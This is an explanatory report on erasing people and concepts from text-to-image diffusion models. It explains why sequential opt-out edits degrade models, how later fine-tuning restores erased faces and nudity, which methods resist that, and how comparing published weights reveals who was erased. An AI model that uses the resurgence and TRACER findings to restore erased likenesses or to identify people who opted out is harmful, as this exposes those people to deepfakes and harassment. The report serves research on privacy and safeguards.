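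Much of the damage comes from making the edits one after another, not just from the number of people erased. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, erased 100 celebrities from the same model in a single joint edit. With SPEED, the CLIP score on everyday scenes fell only from 26.56 to 26.29, whereas in Wu and colleagues' sequence it fell to 22.14. With UCE, it fell to 25.23 in the joint edit and to 13.15 in the sequence. With RECE, however, the score fell to 12.93 even in the joint edit.

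Sun and colleagues found that the joint UCE edit left 58.7 per cent of the erased celebrities recognisable, along with 76.8 per cent of the others. Li and colleagues ran nominally the same test and found 0 per cent of the erased celebrities and 20.9 per cent of the others recognisable. The teams used different recognisers, so their rates are not comparable. UCE's results also vary a great deal with its settings, and the most likely reason for the gap is that the teams gave different weights to erasing and preserving.

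### Why the damage adds up

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, where Carla is on the retain list, Anna's edit changed the output for her name from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the output that the anchor, "a person", used to have. But the anchor's embedding overlaps with Anna's, so the edit also changed the anchor's output, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.36, 1.28).

Now Ben, at (0.8, 0.6), opts out as well. Applying the same formula to the current weights moves Ben's output to (0.36, 1.28). It also moves Anna's output from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.45, 0.85), although her request has not changed, and moves "a person" again, to (0.27, 1.31). After 100 rounds, the outputs for the erased names can be far from where their own edits put them, and the anchor's output can be far from anything that looks like a person.

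When an edit handles one name, the closed-form solution is always a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one change:

$$\Delta_i=u_i v_i^\top$$

For Anna, the column $u$ was (−0.4, 0.8) and the row $v$ was (1, 0). Edit $i$ moves the output for a prompt with embedding $c$ by $k_i u_i$, where $k_i=v_i^\top c$ is how strongly the prompt triggers the edit and $u_i$ sets the direction. The first number in Ben's embedding is 0.8, so Anna's edit moved him 80 per cent as far as it moved her.

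After $N$ edits, a prompt that has nothing to do with any of the erased people has moved by the sum of all these pushes. The squared length of the sum is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i k_i u_i\Big\rVert^2=\sum_i k_i^2\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq j}k_ik_j\,(u_i^\top u_j)$$

The first sum has one term per edit. The second has one term for every ordered pair of edits, so the number of terms grows roughly with the square of the number of edits, from 9,900 for 100 edits to almost a trillion for a million. These cross terms are the interference between edits. They can be positive or negative, and they would largely cancel if their signs were random.

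They do not cancel because all the edits share an anchor. Wu and colleagues split the prompt into a part along the anchor's embedding $a$ and a remainder, $c=s\,a+c_\perp$, so that

$$k_i=s\,(v_i^\top a)+v_i^\top c_\perp$$

If each edit responds to the anchor "person", any prompt that contains some of that concept triggers all the edits at once, and their effects add up.

The columns overlap for a similar reason. Each one points from a name's output to the same place, the output of "person". Even if the embeddings of "person" and all the names were perpendicular and had length one, and the layer passed them through unchanged, any two columns would have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

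This derivation is incomplete. When Wu and colleagues measured the accumulated shift over the 100 edits, it grew steadily for SPEED and far faster for RECE, as expected. But UCE ended with slightly less shift than CEASE on everyday captions, even though its pictures were far worse. This may be because the measurement covers only the tables that produce values, while UCE also edits the keys. The team warns against ranking methods by shift alone.

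### Keeping the edits apart

CEASE (Continual Erasure via Adaptive Subspace Editing) adds two rules to SPEED's calculation. The first adds the anchor to the inputs whose outputs must not change, so that $v_i^\top a=0$ for every edit. This removes every cross term that involves the anchor part of a prompt. The output for "person" then stays the same, which gives later names a fixed target.

The second rule steers each new edit away from the old ones. The program keeps a running total of all past changes to the weights and finds the main directions in which they have pushed the outputs. If the past edits have noticeably affected the name being erased, the program removes any part of the new edit that points in those directions. This makes $u_i^\top u_j$ close to zero for the pairs that matter most. The program stores only the running total, so its memory use does not grow with the length of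 the list.

Protecting the anchor alone raised recognition of retained celebrities from SPEED's 54.4 per cent to 65.2 per cent. The steering rule alone raised it to 63.7 per cent, and using both raised it to 65.9 per cent. The rules add about 2 per cent to SPEED's running time, and a request takes about 13 seconds on one H100 graphics card.

CEASE erases less thoroughly than SPEED. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the judge still identified the erased celebrity in 3.5 per cent of CEASE's pictures, against 0.3 per cent of SPEED's. Part of that gap reflects SPEED's broken pictures, and 3.5 per cent is still low. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gap was much wider. The erased celebrity was still recognisable in 34.2 per cent of CEASE's pictures and 12.2 per cent of SPEED's. SPEED also did slightly better on the retained celebrities, at 72.0 per cent against 69.6. CEASE's scenes were a little closer to the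 unedited model's, but for someone who had opted out, SPEED was plainly the better choice.

SPEED did worse when erasing artists' styles than when erasing celebrities. When Wu and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles in sequence from Stable Diffusion 1.4, SPEED's CLIP score on everyday scenes fell to 13.73, about as low as UCE's, while CEASE's was 25.43. Erasing artists' styles can therefore ruin images of unrelated subjects. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) also removes artists' styles one by one, but shows samples in which other styles and unrelated subjects survive the whole sequence. This suggests that damage across domains depends on the method, though sample images are weaker evidence than scores over 1,000 captions.

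### From 100 edits to a million

Wu and colleagues' sequences stop at 100 edits. They say longer ones would be conceptually straightforward but would take a lot of computation, because each additional edit means generating and scoring thousands of pictures again. The figures below are therefore calculated, not measured. They assume that every edit shifts an unrelated prompt's output by the same amount, 0.01, on a scale where the output itself has length 1.

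If all the shifts point the same way, $N$ of them add up to $0.01N$. If they are all perpendicular, the cross terms vanish and the total is $0.01\sqrt N$. If the average cosine similarity between them is $\rho$, the total is

$$0.01\sqrt{N+N(N-1)\rho}$$

| Number of edits | All aligned | Average similarity 0.01 | All perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
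| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

After 100 edits, an average similarity of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from perfect separation. After a million edits, the same similarity makes the damage a hundred times larger than it would be with perfect separation. A method can therefore pass a test with 100 names even if its edits overlap enough to ruin the model when applied to a whole population. Even perpendicular edits do serious damage, since a shift of 10 is far larger than an output of length 1.

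A layer that takes in 768 numbers produces outputs in at most 768 independent directions, so the 769th edit can't be perpendicular to all the earlier ones and must overlap with at least one. The total would still stay near 10 if the overlaps cancelled on average, but the shared anchor makes that less likely.

Sequential editing is also slow. At 13 seconds each, a million edits would take 150 days, and extra graphics cards would not help, because each edit starts from the weights left by the one before. Handling requests in batches would reduce the total time.

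A company that keeps its original weights can avoid sequential edits. Every month it could return to those weights and compute one joint edit for the full updated list. But it would have to keep a model that can still draw everyone who opted out, and recheck the whole list after each edit. Copies of the weights it had already published would not include the new erasures.

### When no room is left

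A joint edit avoids the build-up but has a limit that CEASE shares. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so if 768 preserved names have linearly independent embeddings, every other embedding is a combination of them. A linear edit that leaves all 768 unchanged therefore changes nothing for any prompt, including the name it is meant to erase. In the two-number example, Carla and the anchor already span the plane, so no linear edit can erase Anna while keeping both fixed.

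When names are erased in sequence, each erased name also uses up a free direction, because later edits must not disturb it. With 100 retained celebrities, the anchor and the empty prompt all held fixed, Stable Diffusion 1.4 has room for 666 exact erasures. No experiment has tested that figure. It assumes that the embeddings are independent, that preservation is exact and that each name has a single embedding. The last assumption makes the figure optimistic, since a name's embedding varies from sentence to sentence.

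An opt-out should also leave everything else unchanged, including bicycles, the Eiffel Tower and everyone who has not asked for erasure, who number far more than 100 celebrities. The embeddings of a few thousand common words almost certainly span all 768 dimensions of the embedding space, so a linear edit that preserved every one of them exactly could not erase anyone.

The model's 16 cross-attention layers do not add room for edits, because they all take the same 768 numbers as input. The method that Sun and colleagues propose does not add room either. It rotates a layer's outputs, whereas the other methods add a change to the layer's weights. A rotation preserves the lengths and angles of the weights, and on 100 celebrities the method did slightly better than SPEED. It left 3.4 per cent of the pictures of erased celebrities recognisable and kept 94.4 per cent of the others. But a rotation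 is also linear, so one that leaves a spanning set of outputs unchanged leaves every output unchanged.

Closed-form edits still work in practice because they only have to preserve the retained names approximately. SPEED treats a direction as free to edit if the retained names barely vary along it, which allows small errors in those names. Li and colleagues found that these errors grow as the retain set gets larger if it isn't pruned.

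A text encoder with longer embeddings has more room for separate edits. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses embeddings of 1,024 numbers. After it went through the same sequence of UCE edits that ruined version 1.4, 68.2 per cent of the retained celebrities were recognisable, down from 75.6 per cent before editing. But 47 per cent of the erased celebrities were also recognisable, so the edits may simply have had less effect on this model. Even embeddings of 4,096 numbers would be too small to offer much room for a list of a million people.

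### Why faces are a hard case

Unlike a violin and a school bus, two people share nearly all their features except those that make them recognisable. Erasing one celebrity therefore also suppresses features that every face needs. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion's pictures of "person" get visibly worse as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 30 to 50.

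Their remedy groups the erased names under a parent concept, such as "person" for celebrities or "bird" for macaws and bald eagles, and trains one LoRA per group. A LoRA is the product of two narrow tables. The first is applied to the input, and the second turns the result into a change to the output. The first table is set in advance to ignore the directions used by descriptions of the parent concept, and only the second is trained. The LoRA then has almost no effect on a prompt for "a person", which is the same protection that CEASE gives its anchor.

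The new method was tested by erasing 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and four pornographic concepts from one model. It kept 83.4 per cent of retained celebrities recognisable, against 78.5 for MACE and 73.6 for UCE, but left 7.5 per cent of the erased ones recognisable, slightly more than MACE's 6.3. In Li and colleagues' tests, which erased only celebrities, either 10 or 50 of them, MACE had kept between 84 and 88 per cent of retained celebrities recognisable. The lists differ, but the gap suggests that also erasing objects and pornography made retained celebrities less recognisable. Retained objects were affected more, with 65.0 per cent still recognisable under the new method and 50.6 under MACE.

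Within the group of people, some are closer than others. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) cites earlier work which found that erasing one concept mainly affects a small neighbourhood of related ones. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, measured how close celebrities are in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the numbers it computes for their names:

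| Pair | Cosine similarity of names |
|---|---|
| Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman | 0.506 |
| Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi | 0.460 |
| Bradley Cooper and Ryan Gosling | 0.421 |
| Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg | 0.401 |
| Barack Obama and Joe Biden | 0.394 |

An edit that erased Ronaldo by pushing along his name's direction would give Messi 46 per cent of the push if nothing protected Messi. The two do not look much alike, but their names are close because captions mention them in the same contexts. A private person's closest neighbours may be people who share their first name or surname, though nobody has measured this.

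*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) compares the damage caused by its method, CARE, with that caused by an earlier one, AdaVD. Both act while the model generates an image and leave its weights unchanged. For each word in the prompt, AdaVD subtracts the part of the word's value vector that lies along the target's direction. That direction also contains the facial structure all people share, so CARE first tilts it away from what a few retained names have in common.

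After Bruce Lee was erased, FID for four other celebrities was between 69 and 75 with MACE, between 5 and 13 with AdaVD, and between 3 and 6 with CARE. With AdaVD, the images of Tom Cruise, the only man among the four, changed most. But when Marilyn Monroe was erased, the images of the two men changed more than those of the two women, so these few cases do not show that physical resemblance predicts the damage. FID also changes with backgrounds and lighting, so it is a poor measure of whether a face is still the right one.

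The clearest result is that filling the retain list with names related to Bruce Lee weakened his erasure, raising the CLIP score of his pictures from 17.2 to 22.9, compared with 30.8 for the unedited model. Tom Cruise's pictures were also further from the originals. Protecting the related names had preserved part of what identified the target. An opt-out system that tried to spare Anna's closest neighbours would therefore leave some of Anna's likeness in the model. Melania Trump, whose direction overlaps more with the retained faces, was the hardest of the three celebrities to erase.

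### Modules that act only when they are needed

The linear limit does not apply to gated edits, which switch on only when a word in the prompt is close enough to the erased name. These edits are non-linear, like ETC's added network, so they can erase Anna without changing how the model draws Ben.

Shivam and colleagues' version shows how a gate works. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the text encoder's numbers as a much longer list with mostly zeros, so that single entries tend to stand for single features. For each target, they compare prompts that name the person with prompts that do not, and derive a direction $\hat d$ that separates the two. When a new prompt arrives, they compute for each word

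$$\alpha=\max\big((z-\mu)^\top\hat d,\;0\big)$$

where $z$ is the word's long list and $\mu$ is the average list for prompts about other people. They then subtract $\alpha\hat d$ from $z$. If the word does not point towards the target, $\alpha$ is zero and nothing happens. If it does, the edit removes exactly the amount it found, so it cannot overshoot.

The test covered eight celebrities and four neighbours of each. A face recogniser compared faces in the edited model's pictures with those in the unedited model's. The average similarity was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for the neighbours. The recogniser found no face in 20.8 per cent of the targets' pictures, so the 0.160 average excludes them. The gate also caught some descriptions. For example, "CEO of Tesla" produced 63 per cent of the signal that Elon Musk's name did.

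Each added person increases what the system must store and run. The autoencoder was trained only once, in about two hours, and each new target then needs about 925 kilobytes. A million people would need 925 gigabytes, which is easy to store but awkward to consult for every word of every prompt.

Other gated methods use more resources. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) explains that CPE must train a separate module for each target, so training time grows with every name. Tu and colleagues' grouped LoRAs took 7.1 megabytes instead of 28.5 for separate ones, but this saving depends on the names sharing a parent concept. ETC uses one module for all its names, but its developers trained it on them together and did not test it on a series of later requests.

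Gates can also open for the wrong person, as face matchers can match the wrong person more often when their lists grow. If each gate opened wrongly for one word in 100,000, a model with a million gates would wrongly open about ten for every word. Shivam and colleagues mostly tested their directions one at a time, and showed sample pictures with two combined.

A provider could avoid most false openings of the gate by looking up the names in a prompt and loading only those names' directions. The gate would then miss descriptions such as "CEO of Tesla" and any spelling not on the list. The whole arrangement also works only on the provider's own servers because, as Shivam and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who controls the code that runs the model can switch it off.

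## Fine-tuning an erased model: when people come back

Further training can bring back celebrities whom an earlier edit removed from an image model's weights. Researchers call this resurgence. People retrain image models all the time. Developers fine-tune them to improve the pictures, companies adapt them to their products, and hobbyists teach them to draw their dogs. Most of these people have no interest in the removed celebrities.

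### A hundred celebrities, before and after

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods. They then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities, including Elizabeth Taylor and George Takei. None of these training pictures showed an erased person. They used the GIPHY detector to measure how often a prompt for an erased celebrity still produced that person.

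| Method | How it erases | Recognised before fine-tuning (%) | Recognised after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDD | Trains the model to treat the name like an empty prompt | 55.6 | 96.5 |
| ESD | Same idea as SDD | 14.4 | 95.0 |
| SalUn | Trains only the weights most closely tied to the name | 36.3 | 93.9 |
| SHS | Same idea as SalUn | 7.5 | 89.3 |
| EraseDiff | Trains the model to forget some things and keep others | 0.0 | 69.3 |
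| MACE | Closed-form edit plus a LoRA for each name | 4.2 | 39.1 |
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the SPEED tests, the same detector recognised about 90 per cent of the unedited model's celebrities, so fine-tuning completely undid ESD's erasure. MACE's erasure held up better, but more than a third of the pictures again showed the erased person. Jennifer Aniston was one of the celebrities who came back.

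Much lighter training also caused some resurgence. In tests with ten celebrities erased by MACE, resurgence was 16 per cent after 1,000 steps on only 50 pictures and 12 per cent after just 20 steps on 250 pictures. Resurgence increased with more pictures or more steps.

The training material was unrelated, as the team describes it, only in the sense that it showed different people. It consisted of portraits, sketches and official photos of famous faces, made with the same kind of prompt that the team used for testing. Training on photos of a dog might disturb the erasure less, but a company that wants its model to draw people better would use material very much like this.

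UCE was the exception. Its score barely moved even when the team fine-tuned every weight in the model, and it was just as steady on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE resists resurgence because it ties the name directly to a generic person in the layers that read the prompt. A less favourable explanation is that UCE may have damaged the model's ability to draw celebrities in general, leaving little for fine-tuning to bring back. In the SPEED tests, a UCE edit of 100 celebrities also ruined most of the celebrities it was meant to keep. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they kept to settings in which the edited models stayed useful, so this may not apply to their edit.

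For six of the seven methods, resurgence did not get worse as the list of erased people grew. With ESD, it rose sharply. The longest list had 100 names, so the result is only mildly encouraging for a list of millions.

Fine-tuning can also make an erased subject appear in a picture of something else. After the team erased cars and several other objects and then fine-tuned the model, a prompt for an airplane sometimes produced a car. This happened with at most 0.8 per cent of 2,000 prompts. The team did not look for the same effect with people. If it occurs with them, an erased person's face could appear in someone else's portrait.

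### How a face returns without a photo

The new pictures did not include Jennifer Aniston, so the information needed to draw her must have survived the erasure. Learning a face from nothing takes much more training. The volunteer's face in *Boogu-Image-0.1* became recognisable only after about 5,000 showings. Most erasure methods change how the model responds to a name, but leave the layers that turn that response into eyes, a jaw and hair largely unchanged. If later training restores the link between the name and the response, even by accident, the model can draw the face again.

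The earlier example with two-number embeddings shows how this could happen. Anna's edit moved the output for her name from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). It also damaged Ben, whose output moved from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.48, 1.24). Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on photos of Ben, and training moves his output back to where it was. The smallest change to the weights that does this is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.32\\-0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

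Anna's embedding is (1, 0), so the same change moves her output by 0.8 times (0.32, −0.64), to about (0.86, 0.29). That is 64 per cent of the way back to her original output, although nobody used a photo of her or typed her name.

If two names have a cosine similarity of $s$, an unprotected edit to one moves the other by $s$ times as much, and repairing the second undoes a fraction $s^2$ of the first edit. For Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, whose names have a similarity of 0.46, that fraction is 21 per cent. A recogniser may well miss a face that is a fifth of the way back, which could partly explain why UCE held up so well. Methods that fine-tune the model to erase a name also change other weights, which this arithmetic does not cover.

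Suriyakumar and colleagues also studied a simplified diffusion model that can be solved exactly. In its simplest case, the model has a single weight $w$ for one direction in the picture. It sees a noisy value $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean value, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\alpha$ sets the mixture, and it estimates the noise as $wx_t$. If $s$ now stands for the variance of $x_0$ in the training pictures, the average squared error is

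$$w^2(\alpha s+1-\alpha)-2w\sqrt{1-\alpha}+1$$

Erasing the direction sets $w$ to zero. But the slope of the error there is $-2\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, so the next training step raises $w$ again. Training stops pushing only when

$$w=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha s+1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.36$, that is 0.8 for pictures with a variance of 1 along the erased direction, and 1.25 for pictures that do not vary along it. Pictures that do not vary along the erased direction can therefore push the weight further from zero than pictures that do. The team's general result, proved only for the linear model, is that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the new training overlaps with the erased directions, however slightly. This explains why an erased weight does not stay at zero, but not why the face that comes back is the erased person's.

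*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives more direct evidence that the ability survives. Liu and Zhang erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tried to restore them. One test used DreamBooth to train the model on pictures of the erased object. The other ran ESD's training in reverse to strengthen the model's response to the object's name. An image classifier measured how often the object appeared.

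| Erased with | Unedited model (%) | After erasure (%) | After reversed ESD training (%) | After DreamBooth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

When the researchers timed both tests on one of the objects, each took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

The DreamBooth result is weak evidence on its own, because DreamBooth can also teach a model something it has never seen. Settling the point would require a comparison with a model that had never learned the objects. The reversed training is stronger evidence. Liu and Zhang describe it as drawing on signals left inside the erased model, although it is unclear from their formula whether the predictions come from that model or from the original. They tested objects and artists' styles, but not people.

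The effect is clearer in image classifiers, which label pictures instead of making them. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training examples, which cut accuracy on those examples to about 50 per cent. Further training on only the remaining examples raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100 per cent.

### Erasures built to survive training

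Later work on image generators found the same weakness for other content. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported that harmless fine-tuning brings back suppressed nudity and violence, and warned that the fine-tuning services companies sell carry the same risk. A customer can therefore undo an erasure without access to the weights. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for fine-tuned image models, adds that such failures are hard to notice because the model's ordinary pictures stay as good or improve.

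One response is to rehearse the later training while erasing. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, built a method called ResAlign that makes this total small:

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the weights after a short simulated fine-tuning. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model cannot produce the unwanted content, and $R$ measures how far its other pictures differ from the original model's. The bracketed term penalises any harm that the simulated training brings back. The method repeats the simulation with different pictures, learning rates and numbers of steps, and one run takes about an hour on one graphics card.

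The team tested it on sexual content. The table shows the percentage of pictures a nudity detector flagged before and after 200 steps of fine-tuning on two collections of harmless pictures.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ pictures | After DiffusionDB pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36.0 | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

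Most of the improvement came from varying the simulated training. In a test on the DreamBench++ pictures, a version that always simulated the same training ended at 18.3 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for the full method.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, take a different approach, which depends on where in the network the erasure is stored. Each cross-attention layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, and each head has its own queries, keys and values. The team fine-tuned an unedited Stable Diffusion on dogs, cats, backpacks, toy cars and flowers, using three common methods, and tracked how much each head's output changed. They looked for heads whose output kept both its direction and its strength. To compare directions, they computed

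$$\text{Sim}=\frac{\lVert U_0^\top U\rVert^2}{8}$$

where $U_0$ holds the eight main directions of the head's output before fine-tuning and $U$ the eight after. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. For strength, they took the ratio of the average output size after training to the size before, and used the absolute value of its logarithm, so that doubling and halving count equally. Then they ranked the heads by how stable they stayed under all three methods and kept the top 30.

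When someone fine-tunes an erased model, the outputs of these stable heads end up closer to the original model's than those of other heads. The team's method, SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure), therefore freezes the 30 heads during erasure, so that the erasure changes only the rest of the network. The team erased guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style, each from a separate model, and then fine-tuned the models on four photos of a dog. They used DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, which changes only a small part of the weights. The table shows the percentage of ordinary prompts that still produced the erased subject.

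| Erased subject | Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Guns | ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Guns | SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Nudity | ESD | 44 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| Nudity | ResAlign | 12 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Nudity | SHACE | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Van Gogh's style | ResAlign | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
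| Van Gogh's style | SHACE | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Of these three methods, SHACE has the lowest rate after each kind of fine-tuning, except for a tie with ESD on Van Gogh's style after LoRA. Much of its lead over ResAlign existed before fine-tuning. Another method the team tested, UCE, did slightly better than SHACE on Van Gogh's style after DreamBooth, at 2 per cent against 4. Prompts designed to bring back the erased subject worked more often. For guns, they worked 10 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 16 to 22 per cent afterwards.

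Freezing some of the heads clearly helps, but the evidence that they must be the stable ones is weak. With no heads frozen, guns returned in 34 per cent of pictures after DreamBooth. Freezing 30 heads at random cut that to 4 per cent, as did freezing the 30 least stable heads, while freezing the stable heads that SHACE selects cut it to 6 per cent. SHACE's selection did better against specially designed prompts, 16 per cent of which succeeded after DreamBooth, compared with 42 per cent for the random heads, but most of that gap existed before the fine-tuning.

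None of the three erased subjects was a person, and SHACE was tested on one erased subject at a time. ResAlign's main tests were on sexual content. When a gun-erased SHACE model was fine-tuned on photos of a person, guns returned in only 4 per cent of pictures, but those photos had little in common with the erased subject. An opt-out faces the harder case that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested, in which one set of faces is erased and someone then trains the model on other faces. No published result shows whether ResAlign or SHACE would keep the faces erased in that case, or with a hundred names erased at once. SHACE also requires finding the stable heads again for each new base model.

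### Teaching a model a person on purpose

Neither method is meant to stop someone from deliberately restoring a particular person. Li, Gu and colleagues consider perfect resistance to deliberate retraining difficult, if not impossible, because the attacker can teach the model the erased subject as if it were new. Li, Xiong and colleagues likewise offer no guarantee if someone trains the model on the erased subject itself.

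Both teams count it as a success that their models can still learn new subjects. After using SHACE to erase guns from a model, the team taught it a new person from four photos. The likeness score was 0.640, compared with 0.641 for the unedited model. This is good for a user who wants pictures of herself, but it also means that a hardened model would probably learn Anna's face as easily as any other if a stranger fine-tuned it on photos of her.

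Anyone with open weights can fine-tune them on photos of a person and share the result as a small file, such as a LoRA. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024, and 80 per cent of the models were LoRAs. The number of people depicted is probably smaller than the number of models, since several uploaders can make models of the same celebrity, but the count leaves out models shared privately.

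The team also examined 2,083 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face that targeted identifiable people. Of these, 96 per cent targeted women. Many of the tags and descriptions on Civitai pointed to sexual use, and the researchers found no sign that any of the people had agreed.

The subjects were not all famous. One person whose model was tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some uploaders said they had used as few as 20 pictures. Downloads were also spread across many models. By the team's figures, the 100 most popular received about 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total, and the others averaged nearly 400 each.

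Erasing a name from the base model does little against these files, because each one adds the face back. The website that hosts the file has to enforce the opt-out. Hugging Face's rules already banned content published without the consent of the people shown, yet Hawkins and colleagues found 197 such models there. Civitai let people ask for the removal of their likeness, but its rules mainly covered pictures displayed on the site and did not clearly ban models of people who had not agreed. Uploads were concentrated enough for enforcement to matter, since 2,804 users had posted all the "Celebrity" models and one of them had posted 975.

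### Checking every version again

A provider has to reapply every opt-out each time it updates its model, because fine-tuning can undo earlier erasures and a model trained from scratch has none. The simplest way to do this is to finish all other training, erase everyone on the opt-out list in one joint edit, and then test the result.

The check has to cover everyone who ever opted out, not only the people the provider had to erase last time. A person with 50 captioned photos in one training collection may have 500 in the next, enough for the new model to draw her from her name. Her request may need no edit for years and then need one, so the provider has to keep her on the list for as long as it releases models.

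A provider needs to generate about 300 pictures per person to rule out a 1 per cent chance that the model still draws that person. Li, Xiong and colleagues generated about one picture per second on one graphics card. At that speed, checking a million people would take nine and a half years on one card, or three and a half days on a thousand. Every new version would need the same check, so weekly releases would keep the thousand cards busy half the time.

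Checking a random sample takes far less computing time than checking everyone. If the provider checks 3,000 people chosen at random from the million and finds that none has come back, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of the list has. The check would take about ten days on one card, or one day on ten cards. But up to about 1,000 people could still have come back, and the sample would not identify them. Sampling can therefore help a provider decide whether to repeat the whole edit, but it cannot assure any particular person that her opt-out still works.

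Customers' fine-tuned versions are harder to check, because a fine-tuning service may create thousands of them, each after a few minutes of training. A quick test might generate 30 pictures of each of 30 erased people, which takes 15 minutes. That would almost certainly catch a failure as large as the one Suriyakumar and colleagues found with MACE, but it could easily miss a failure in which one erased person in a hundred comes back.

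Nobody can check the copies of open weights that strangers fine-tune at home. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer should have to make an erasure permanent, or whether responsibility passes to the person whose training undid it, perhaps unknowingly. Developers cannot guarantee permanent erasure with current methods, and a hobbyist who trains a model on pictures of her dog has no list of the people who opted out and no photos to recognise them by.

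## Working out from the model who opted out

Someone who opts out may not want other people to know. If she is avoiding a former partner who has made fake pictures of her, he could take her request as proof that the pictures hurt her. But erasing a person from a model, or refusing requests for pictures of her, changes how the system responds to prompts about her, and outsiders can sometimes detect the change.

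In October, *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACER, a program that compares a published base model with its edited version and infers which concepts the publisher erased and how many. One of the paper's examples is a provider that erases a few people for privacy. Anyone can still draw those people with the base model, but they can't tell from that model alone whom the provider chose to protect.

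### Why an edit leaves a trace

An edit that erases Anna has to change the model's response to her name, and a good edit changes little else. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves only the edit, which depends heavily on her name. In the example with two-number embeddings, the closed-form edit that protected only Carla shifted Anna's output by 0.89, Ben's by 0.72 and Carla's not at all. When Ben was also on the retain list, the shifts were 0.61 for Anna, 0.36 for Ben and 0.21 for Carla. Ben's shift fell from 80 per cent of Anna's to 59 per cent, so protecting him made Anna easier to identify as the person erased.

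Erasure by fine-tuning leaves a similar trace. Each training step changes a layer's weights by roughly a column of numbers multiplied by a row, where the row is the layer's input. If the training prompts contain Anna's name, the name's embedding contributes to each of those rows.

Ranking names by how far their outputs moved would still be misleading, because Ben would come second although he never asked for anything. TRACER looks for a small group of words that together account for the whole change. When only Carla is protected, the edit responds to a single direction, Anna's, so no change is left for Ben's name to account for once the program has counted hers. Deng and colleagues tested a version that ranked the words only once, on models from which they had erased five objects. It found 56 to 83 per cent of the erased objects, depending on the erasure method, while the full program found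 all of them.

The same search also gives the number of erased concepts. While some remain to be found, the leading candidate stands out clearly from the rest. After the last one is found, the remaining words look much alike, and the program ends the list there.

### How well TRACER works

Deng and colleagues erased between one and 20 everyday objects from a model and searched a vocabulary of 1,000 object names for them. A result counted as correct only if it contained every erased object and nothing else. They tried 12 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each only on sets small enough for the method to erase without ruining the model. With TRACER, they recovered the exact set every time, except with ESD on five objects and ConceptPrune on ten, where they succeeded for 94 per cent of the edited models. Only UCE and ScaPre could handle 20 objects, and TRACER recovered all 20 from both.

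The lowest score on two newer image models was also 94 per cent. It was 90 per cent on two video models and 92 per cent on artists' styles. Each search took seconds on one graphics card.

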